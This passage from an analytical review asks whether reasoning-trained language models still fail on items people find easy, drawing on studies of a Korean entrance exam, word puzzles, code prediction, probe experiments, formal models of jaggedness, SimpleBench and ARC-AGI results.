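Suppose a hypothetical model answers ten questions in each tier. Without reasoning, it does worse than people on six hard questions and nine easy ones. With reasoning, it does worse on one hard question and six easy ones. Reasoning lowers the share of questions on which the model does worse than people by 0.5 in the hard tier and 0.3 in the easy tier, so DRG is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, or +20 percentage points.

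A second invented model goes from ten errors to seven in the hard tier and from two to one in the easy tier. Its DRG is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, or +20, the same as the first model's. But the first model's remaining errors are mostly on easy questions, while the second model's are mostly on hard ones. DRG measures where reasoning improved results, so it can't show on its own where a model still fails.

The paper is inconsistent about what a DRG score means. Its opening illustration presents a model with a DRG of +18 as failing where people fail, and a model with −4 as failing on easy questions. But under the paper's definition, a model gets a positive score if its reasoning helped it most on the hard questions. Later, the paper describes the lowest-scoring models as weak on hard questions, then says they all tend to overcomplicate textbook-level ones.

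Models with similar accuracy can have different gains. GPT-5 scored 94.1% with a DRG of −4.0, and GPT-5.1 scored 93.2% with a DRG of +18.0. Across 22 model families, the correlation between DRG and accuracy was only 0.34. The researchers also contrast Claude Sonnet 4 (−4.0) with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (+24.3) and describe their accuracy as comparable, but the full results list accuracies of 31.9% and 49.3%, so the pair is a poor example.

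The ranking of the models hardly changed when the researchers moved the boundaries between the tiers, but it was less stable when they changed how they turned reasoning on. For eight families, they had originally replaced the ordinary model with a separately trained reasoning version. When they recalculated DRG using the ordinary model alone, three of the eight moved to a different group, and the DRG of the Korean model Kanana-2 went from +0.8 to −16.6.

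### Limits of the exam data

On the exam, 203 of the 339 questions offered five options, but the models had to write an answer to every question. The human error rates for those 203 are therefore only an approximate guide to how hard the questions were without the options. Park and colleagues checked this on the other 136 questions, which had always required a written answer. The models' accuracy on these followed the same pattern as on the full set, and the DRG scores for the two sets correlated at 0.72.

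GPT-5 marked the answers. On questions with whole-number answers, its marks matched those of a fixed rule in 99.3% of the cases where the rule could extract an answer. The exams are public, so models may have seen the questions in training. But the researchers found no drop in GPT-5's accuracy on the 2025 exam, which took place after its training data ended, so simple memorization is unlikely to explain the results. They caution that DRG describes outcomes and doesn't show whether a model reasoned well.

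The paper doesn't discuss how time pressure may affect the human error rates. Examinees have 100 minutes for the whole exam, and some errors on the last questions probably come from people who ran out of time. The models had no time limit, so a high human error rate may partly reflect time pressure that the models didn't face.

### Code, short stories and word puzzles

Four other studies compared people and models on the same items. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, had them predict the output of obfuscated code, which is code deliberately made hard to read without changing what it does. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tested abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for what happened.

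The other two used word games. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Tuck and Verma (2025), used the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players form as many words as they can from seven letters. *The Shared Word*, by van Noord and Voors (2026), used Dutch puzzles that give three clues, each to a different meaning of the same word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer all lead to "advocaat".

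| Study | Items | People | How models and people compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 20 short functions, each in five versions | 50 computer science students | Correlation of 0.30 to 0.47 for four reasoning models, 0.02 to 0.10 for three others |
| Arthur | 160 choices between two explanations | 120, about 30 per item | Correlation of 0.67 between the combined accuracy of eight models and people's accuracy |
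| Tuck and Verma | 2,710 words in 58 puzzles | 10,000 per puzzle | Correlation of 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model |
| van Noord and Voors | 200 puzzles | Three answers per puzzle | GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.3% of the puzzles that all three people solved and 72.5% of those that none did |

In the code study, the reasoning models tended to fail on the same programs as students, while one instruction-tuned model (trained to follow instructions but not to reason) and two coding models did not. This might mean that reasoning training makes errors more human-like, but all seven models were small and came from different companies, so other differences could be responsible. The correlation is also a poor measure of skill. Phi-4 Mini had the highest, 0.47, but got only 3% to 6% of the answers right. The few programs it could handle tended to be ones that students also found easier.

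Le and colleagues found that the most experienced students were right 56% of the time on programs with misleading variable names, compared with 40% on the original code, while the accuracy of the two strongest models fell by more than ten points. The number of experienced students was probably small, so this contrast needs a larger test.

In a typical item from the abductive study, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The question is whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance, and the intended answer is the phone. People chose the intended answer 78.8% of the time overall, 82.5% on the items that DeepSeek R1 got right, and 47.8% on those it got wrong.

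With two options, 47.8% is about what people would get by guessing. The items that R1 missed may therefore be unclear rather than hard, or their answer key may be questionable. If the stated answer is wrong or debatable, people and models will both be marked wrong for the same sensible choice, which raises the correlation. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models are reasoning rather than remembering answers. The errors do make memorization less likely, but ambiguous items would also produce them.

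The 0.67 correlation also combines eight models, which averages out the quirks of each. Correlations for single models were weaker, at 0.42 for gpt-oss-20b, 0.53 for R1 and 0.60 for Qwen3-32B.

### Easy words that models miss

The Spelling Bee study has the most striking failures on easy items. When "data" was a possible answer, 91.1% of human solvers found it, but the models missed it 93.8% of the time. The models also missed "papa" 95.7% of the time and "toon" 92.3%, though about nine in ten solvers found each word. Tuck and Verma hypothesize, but did not test, that repeated letters and unusual spellings lead models to assign such words a low probability when there is no sentence around them.

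The miss rates depend heavily on which models were tested. Of the study's 39 combinations of model and setting, 30 used Qwen3 models and 18 had thinking turned off. The best Qwen3 model found only 23% of all the words, so nearly any word would have a high miss rate. "Data" appeared in five puzzles, so the 39 combinations had 195 chances to find it, and they did so 12 times. GPT-5-mini, the strongest model, had 15 of those chances and could have made all 12 finds.

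The word "loll" is better evidence that the strongest models have the weakness too. The 39 combinations found it twice in 117 chances. GPT-5-mini had nine of those chances, so it missed the word at least seven times, while 83% of solvers found it.

Still, missing a word from a long list is a milder failure than giving a wrong answer. The models never used a forbidden letter in their final lists. They also did not know how many words to look for, while human solvers could see hints that included the number of remaining words by first letter and length.

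In the Dutch study, the curators picked the puzzles for human solvers, and nobody removed a puzzle because a model had solved it. The study also included newer models, so it provides the best evidence here about the strongest models of 2026. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved, grouped by how many of the three people had solved them.

| Model and setting | No one | One person | Two people | All three |
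|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, no reasoning training | 21.3 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.5 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 95.3 |

Reasoning helped Sol at every level, and most on the puzzles that no more than one person had solved. The gap between the first and last columns shrank from 41 points to 23. At maximum reasoning, Sol still failed about one in 20 of the puzzles that all three people had solved. These failures account for roughly 12% of its errors.

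Three people's answers are a coarse measure of a puzzle's difficulty. If half of all Dutch speakers could solve a puzzle, there would be a one in eight chance that all three people solved it, and it would then count as one of the easiest. So some of Sol's errors in the last column may be on puzzles that many people would miss. Other errors occurred because Sol ran out of tokens while reasoning. Van Noord and Voors classified 28 answers from Sol that they had first marked wrong, and seven were empty for this reason. In such cases, the models mostly kept going over the same candidate words.

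### Reasoning traces and human difficulty

Models tend to reason for longer on questions that people find harder. On the Korean exam, each extra percentage point of examinees who got a question wrong was associated with about 102 more tokens of reasoning. At that rate, a question that 90% missed would get about 8,000 more tokens than one that 10% missed. In the abductive study, models produced longer traces on questions that people took longer to answer, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55 after controlling for question length. DeepSeek V3, which has no reasoning training, had a correlation of 0.20, but the difference between it and R1 could be due to chance.

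The models' failures follow human difficulty less closely. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal values of several models after the models had read a mathematics problem but before they had written anything. The roughly 4,000 problems come from American school competitions, and each has a difficulty score calculated from students' results. The probes' predictions correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with this score, but at only 0.40 to 0.64 with how often the model itself would solve the problem.

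A simple predictor that used only a problem's words reached a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty, so much of the information about that difficulty is in the text. The model's own success became harder to predict as it reasoned more. For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation for success fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high, while the correlation for human difficulty stayed at about 0.83.

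Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-20b wrote longer traces on problems that students found hard, even when it solved those problems reliably. So a long trace is better evidence that people would struggle with a question than that the model will get it wrong. This could explain why models write short traces on some easy questions and then get them wrong, though the study didn't examine such questions.

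Part of the decline at high effort may come from the measurement. gpt-oss-20b attempted each problem only five times, so its success rate on each could take just six values. A model that solves more problems also leaves fewer failures for a probe to predict.

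## Whether reasoning training made abilities more even

On the Korean entrance exam, reasoning cut the models' average error rate on the easier questions from 54% to 17%. Their scores on the hard questions rose by less, so their performance became less even, and the gap between easy and hard questions widened from 20 points to 24.

People who ask whether reasoning has made a model's abilities more even may be asking whether the model now fails less often on items that people find easy (a higher floor), or whether its scores on easy and hard items have moved closer together (a smaller spread).

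### The floor and the spread

The table uses invented numbers. A model answers 100 questions that people find easy and 100 that they find hard, and its developer then trains it further in one of three ways.

| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| After training, result A | 80 | 95 | 15 |
| After training, result B | 95 | 90 | 5 |
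| After training, result C | 65 | 65 | 0 |

In result A, the model's lowest score rises, but its scores become more spread out. It also does better on hard questions than on easy ones, which people find strange. In result C, the model scores equally well on both, but it fails more easy questions than before, so few users would want it.

Whether the spread has shrunk can also depend on the measure. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1% on easy questions and from 50% to 10% on hard ones. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 9. But the model used to be five times as likely to miss a hard question as an easy one, and now it is ten times as likely.

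Real results differ too. On the Dutch word puzzles, reasoning narrowed the score gap between puzzles that all three people solved and puzzles that none of them solved from 41 points to 23. On the Korean exam, the gap grew. The exam figure is an average over many models, including some weak ones. The Dutch figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already solved most of the easy puzzles and had more room to improve on the others. The lowest scores rose in both cases, but reasoning doesn't always raise them. On the edited puzzles with the infertile rabbits, switching thinking on lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models by more than 25 points.

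### Why a better model can stay uneven

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats jaggedness as an economic problem for users, who can't tell in advance where a product is reliable. The model places all possible questions along a line, with similar questions close together. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points on the line. It estimates the answers in between by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next, while the true answers follow a random path between them.

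Its error variance is the average squared distance between its answer and the true one. For a question at position $x$ between known points at $a$ and $b$, this is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The variance is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In the middle of a gap of length 4 it is 2 × 2 / 4 = 1, and in the middle of a gap of length 36 it is 18 × 18 / 36 = 9. The AI is therefore good in some places and bad in others, even though it does as well everywhere as the known points allow.

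In this model, making an AI bigger means adding known points, and doubling their number halves the average gap. If the two gaps above shrink to 2 and 18, the variances at their midpoints fall to 0.5 and 4.5. Both answers improve, but one still has nine times the variance of the other. Gans proves that the relative unevenness of the gaps stays the same at every scale, and suggests that this is why surprising failures continue while benchmark scores rise.

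The proof assumes that new points land at random. A developer who put new points in the longest gaps would make the model more even. Gans calls this regularity, and argues that its benefit relative to further scaling is greater once a model is already large.

### Two ways that reasoning could help

Gans also models reasoning, as an extra estimate that the AI works out for the question in front of it. The estimate has its own random error, with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, which is independent of the error in the first answer. Combining the two gives a new variance of

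$$\sigma_T^2 = \frac{\sigma^2\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

He compares this with a simpler case in which reasoning multiplies every variance by the same fraction $\theta$. The table shows both cases for questions with variances of 9 and 1, using $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = 1$ in the first case and $\theta = 0.1$ in the second.

| | Harder question | Easier question | Ratio |
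|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Reasoning adds an independent estimate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Reasoning cuts all variances by 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

The harder question ends up with the same variance whether reasoning adds an independent estimate or cuts the variance proportionally. An independent estimate removes most of the difference between the questions, because it helps most where the first answer was worst. The final variance can't exceed $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, however uncertain that answer was. A proportional cut lowers the variance on both questions but leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

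In Gans's formal result, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is an upper limit on the remaining error. He also describes it as a floor that reasoning can't get below, but his formula contradicts this, because the error on the easier question falls to 0.5 when $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is 1.

He prefers the independent estimate and says that it captures a common pattern, but he doesn't measure which case fits real models. The answer probably depends on the task. A model that spells out "strawberry" before counting gets information that its direct answer didn't use, which is close to an independent estimate. A model that recites the famous chameleon proof in its trace uses the same memory that would have misled its direct answer. If both estimates contain the same error, combining them doesn't reduce the variance, so a variance of 9 stays at 9.

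In both cases the variance always falls, so reasoning cannot make an answer worse. The model therefore cannot account for Claude Opus 4's trace about the two games, in which it reached 2 and then settled on 26.

### Where the unevenness might come from

Gans takes the scattered points as given. Two other papers from 2026 look for the cause in training.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, treat training as a limited budget of changes to the model's parameters, divided unequally among abilities. They prove that if a few abilities keep receiving most of the budget, the gains across abilities must differ by at least a certain amount. They predict that scaling up training with a narrow goal need not remove the unevenness, and that giving a neglected ability its own training goal can revive it. This would fit the case of DeepSeek's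 R1-Zero, which was rewarded only for mathematics, coding and logic and did less well at writing. But almost any result is compatible with the prediction that scaling "need not" help, and the theory would need support from measurements taken during a large model's training.

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) ran experiments on tiny networks, using a game he invented whose rules and correct answers he knew completely. In each round, the network sees a board on which four records each add a weight to one of five slots. Only the total in the first slot matters. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board has a 50% chance of a low total and a 25% chance of a high one. When it is on, these chances are reversed. The network has to predict the chances for the next board,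 so it needs to add up the first slot and remember whether the switch is on.

Tsiokos trained three networks of about 40,000 parameters on the predictions alone. Their average error was less than 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that used only the current board. He then tested them on histories he had constructed, such as one decisive board followed by several middling ones. In the worst cases, their predictions were off by about 0.25, which is the distance between the two sets of chances, so the networks were predicting roughly as if the switch were in the wrong position.

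He used probes, like those in the letter-counting studies, to find out what the networks had learned about addition. After training, a probe could recover the total in the first slot 97–98% of the time. For the other four slots, which the predictions don't need, it succeeded only 5–10% of the time, down from 24–37% before training. In a later group of networks, he checked all 24,435 possible sets of totals and found 473 misread boards, 433 of them within one unit of a cutoff between low, middling and high.

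Other experiments tested separately whether a network had the right totals and whether it used them. Some networks learned to output the totals as well as the predictions, but they still misread between 331 and 725 boards. When Tsiokos fed the totals they output into the prediction, the number fell to between 39 and 117. He also started from a part that added perfectly and continued training on the predictions alone. This improved the predictions but damaged the addition they depended on. After a single update with the usual training method, the part added correctly in only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases in the three runs.

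The small Llama and Qwen models that held information about a word's letters but didn't use it in their answers seem to have a similar problem. The likeness is only suggestive, because Tsiokos's networks don't handle language or write reasoning traces, and he left some of their errors unexplained. He writes that whether the result holds in larger systems is "a test to run".

### Measuring jumps between similar tasks

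A performance gap between easy and hard items doesn't show whether a model is unpredictable, because its ability could decline gradually with difficulty or jump up and down between tasks that look alike. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) measured these jumps directly.

The researchers used a program to generate 50 new two-player betting games related to poker. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches against each other. For each game, the researchers calculated five measures of complexity without using any model's results, such as the number of situations a player can face and how much the best current move depends on later play. They predicted each model's strength on each game from that game's five measures and the model's strength on the other 49 games. If a model's ability changes smoothly from game to game, its actual strength will be close to the predictions.

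The index of local jaggedness, $J$, is the typical size of a model's departures from these predictions after removing the part that comes from luck in the deals:

$$J = \sqrt{\text{variance of departures} - \text{variance due to luck}}$$

If the departures have a variance of 0.05 and luck accounts for 0.04 of it, $J$ is 0.1. The unit is each game's typical swing in winnings under random play.

Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest player, was by far the most jagged at 0.35. Qwen 3.5 scored 0.17, and the leading models of April 2026 scored between 0.08 and 0.12. The values for GPT-6 Astra and two other models from September are less precise because those models faced only one opponent on most games.

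Stronger models are more even on this index. Part of the difference may come from Llama 3.3's very large losses, since a model that loses heavily has more room for its results to vary. The index also measures advantage over other models, and nobody tested how people do at these games.

In the study's one experiment that isolates reasoning, four models played the same deals at low and high reasoning effort. All four won more at high effort, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips per game, though only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant. The researchers did not report $J$ for the two effort levels, so it is unknown whether the extra reasoning made the models more even or just better.

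### What o1 changed and what it kept

McCoy, Yao, Friedman and colleagues (2024) gave the first careful answer to whether reasoning training made abilities more even, within weeks of o1's release. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, they repeated tests on which earlier models had done better when the right answer was probable text. Probability shouldn't matter for these tasks. For example, decoding a message in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet works the same way whether the hidden sentence is ordinary or odd.

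o1 did much better than its predecessors, and it improved most on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. It still did better on probable answers than on improbable ones, and it used fewer reasoning tokens on them. The floor had risen, but part of the old unevenness remained.

Two later studies point to related effects, such as models solving riddles more often when they have memorized them and missing unusual words like "loll" in the Spelling Bee. Neither study repeated the cipher or acronym tasks, so they can't show how much of o1's sensitivity to probability remains in the models of 2026.

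### SimpleBench

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning with questions meant to be easy for people and hard for models. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026), an essay arguing that models now make fewer silly mistakes, gives the example of a question about how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan after three minutes. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five attempts at every question.

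SimpleBench's website, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, gives a human baseline of 83.7% and lists Claude Fable as the best model, at 81.9%. *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, reports higher scores from a leaderboard copied on 8 September, but marks them as unverified. It also lists Claude Fable 5 at 81.9%, so the text on SimpleBench's website probably predates the newer results.

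| Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 41.7 | SimpleBench, 2024 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 61.6 | SimpleBench, November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4 | SimpleBench, November 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9 | SimpleBench and Tabbit |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6 | Tabbit, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5 | Tabbit, September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6 | Tabbit, September 2026 |
| Nine people | 83.7 | SimpleBench |

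The best score has doubled in about two years, and all the models in the table are reasoning models, so much of this progress came after the move to reasoning training. It is much less clear whether models have overtaken people. According to Tabbit, nine participants answered 25 questions each, so even if all 225 answers were independent, the human average would be uncertain by about five points either way. People also got about one question in six wrong, so the set as a whole isn't trivial.

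The models also had a useful hint for a test of trick questions. The standard prompt that Epoch AI quotes describes the model as an expert who should "always pick the most realistic answer", an instruction that few chatbot users would include with a question.

OpenAI's models have improved much more on research mathematics than on everyday questions. GPT-5 Pro scored 61.6% on SimpleBench and a then-record 13% on the original FrontierMath Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.6% on SimpleBench and 97.6% on the corrected version of Tier 4, gains of 22 and about 85 points. The gap between the two tests shrank from 49 points to 14, but the newer model does better on research mathematics than on questions about melting ice cubes, which is more surprising than the reverse. The comparison is rough, since Epoch AI corrected many of the mathematics problems in between and the SimpleBench score is the one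 that Tabbit couldn't verify.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a non-profit, builds tests of whether an AI can work out unfamiliar rules without specialist knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. At launch, the best reasoning systems scored below 10%. A year later, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*, models were close to the maximum score.

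The 100% human score that ARC Prize lists for ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people, out of nine or ten on average, solved at least part of each task, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. If ten people tried each task and exactly two solved it, the listed score would be 100%, although the average person solved 20% of the tasks. The post's writer knows of nobody who has solved all 120 tasks in the set used for ranking AI systems. These tasks show that models were once far behind people on unfamiliar puzzles, but many are too hard to count as trivial.

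ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026, with 135 small interactive games. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the same blog post, against a human baseline of 100%.

GPT-6 Astra's results from September depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. The model scored 63% on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99% on a new harness with an adapter for the provider's own features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI advertises the second result as 99.9%. Both results come from the same model, so the difference isn't progress between models. The 63% score is the right one to compare with the spring's scores,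 and even that is an enormous rise in a few months.

ARC Prize also changed the scoring. It had originally compared a model's actions with those of the second-best person on each level, but found that one unusually lucky run could set the standard. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize therefore moved to a baseline closer to typical play. The easier baseline raises a model's score on levels it finishes slowly, but not on levels it never finishes, so it can account for only a small part of the rise.

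Once a leading model had worked out how a game operated, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected that a model might solve a game but need far more exploration than a person. Results were instead closer to all or nothing, so a model's average score is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular level.

### Failures that people found by looking for them

People found most of the best-known failures by looking for them. Malek and colleagues rewrote an unpuzzle if models could solve it, and Wu and colleagues kept an impossible request only if a model had fallen for it. A sceptic can reasonably object that sets built this way are weak evidence of how often ordinary users will see such errors.

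Suppose a model always answers 900 of 1,000 easy questions correctly and gets each of the other 100 right half the time, so its accuracy is 95%. A tester asks each question once and publishes the roughly 50 that the model got wrong. All of them come from the 100 that it sometimes gets wrong, so the model will score about 50% when someone runs the published set again.

Now suppose a second model is equally accurate overall but unreliable on a different 100 questions. None of the published questions is among them, so it will score 100% on the published set. A reader who sees scores rise from 50% to 100% will conclude that performance on the weakest areas has improved, when the errors have only moved to questions that nobody collected.

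This weakens the evidence from tests like SimpleBench, whose makers wanted questions that would still challenge the models of the time, but it doesn't explain everything. The leading models from different companies all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring, so the test can't have been built around one model's weaknesses, and the later rise in scores is real.

This selection effect also doesn't apply to every failure in the earlier cases. Nobody chose the Korean exam questions or the Dutch puzzles because a model had failed them, and reasoning models still got some of the easiest ones wrong. Li and colleagues used human ratings to decide which matched pairs to keep, and GPT-5.4 missed about half of the presence constraints. But they set out to study a weakness they already knew about, so their pairs don't show how common it is in everyday requests. Tsiokos registered his pass criteria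 before running each study, and none of the networks he trained on predictions alone met them. He says his constructed histories locate failures but don't show how often they occur.

None of these studies samples its questions randomly from what people ask chatbots. Gans argues that users meet weak spots more often than a benchmark suggests. He compares the gaps in an AI's knowledge to the spans of a bridge, which alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. A benchmark that takes one question from every region counts short and long gaps equally, while users spend most of their time in the long ones.

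That holds if users' questions are spread evenly over everything that could be asked, but they probably aren't. People tend to ask about things that other people have written about, and a model trained on that writing should know those topics best. Ordinary users would then see fewer failures than the bridge suggests, and a tester who makes up odd questions would see more.

### Human illusions

People also make mistakes that look absurd to an observer. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer, even after the viewer has measured both. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although the ark was Noah's, and no one concludes from this that they can't read. The question works much like an unpuzzle, since it changes one word in a familiar story and people answer the familiar version.

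The comparison with people is a good reason not to conclude from a single silly answer that a model can't reason. It is less useful for deciding whether models' failures matter, because that depends on which problems they fail on. On the riddles that both groups answered, people did better than models on the edited versions and worse on the real ones, so the two groups have different weaknesses.

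Human illusions also stay the same over time, as the Müller-Lyer illusion has for as long as psychologists have studied it, so people can learn to allow for them. A model's weaknesses can change with every release, so users may have to learn them again.

### Separating reasoning training from everything else

The comparisons over time can't show what reasoning training did, because newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and later training. The newer models have also had more chance to learn the tests. SimpleBench publishes some of its questions, and *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* warns that developers can optimize a model for such a test without improving it in general.

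Comparing a reasoning model's answers with thinking on and off measures what the trace adds on a given question. It misses any effect of reinforcement learning on direct answers, because the model has the same trained parameters in both modes. The comparison may also make reasoning look better than it is, if the training taught the model to rely on a trace and made its direct answers worse.

A cleaner test would train two copies of one base model, only one of them with reinforcement learning on problems a program can check. DeepSeek V3 and R1 come close, since both were trained from the same base model. They scored about the same on the edited puzzles, so reasoning training made little difference there, although V3 had other training that R1 did not. To answer both questions, the two copies would need to be tested on the same easy and hard items, chosen by human error rates before any model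 had seen them, with several wordings of each item to catch jumps in accuracy that a single wording would miss.
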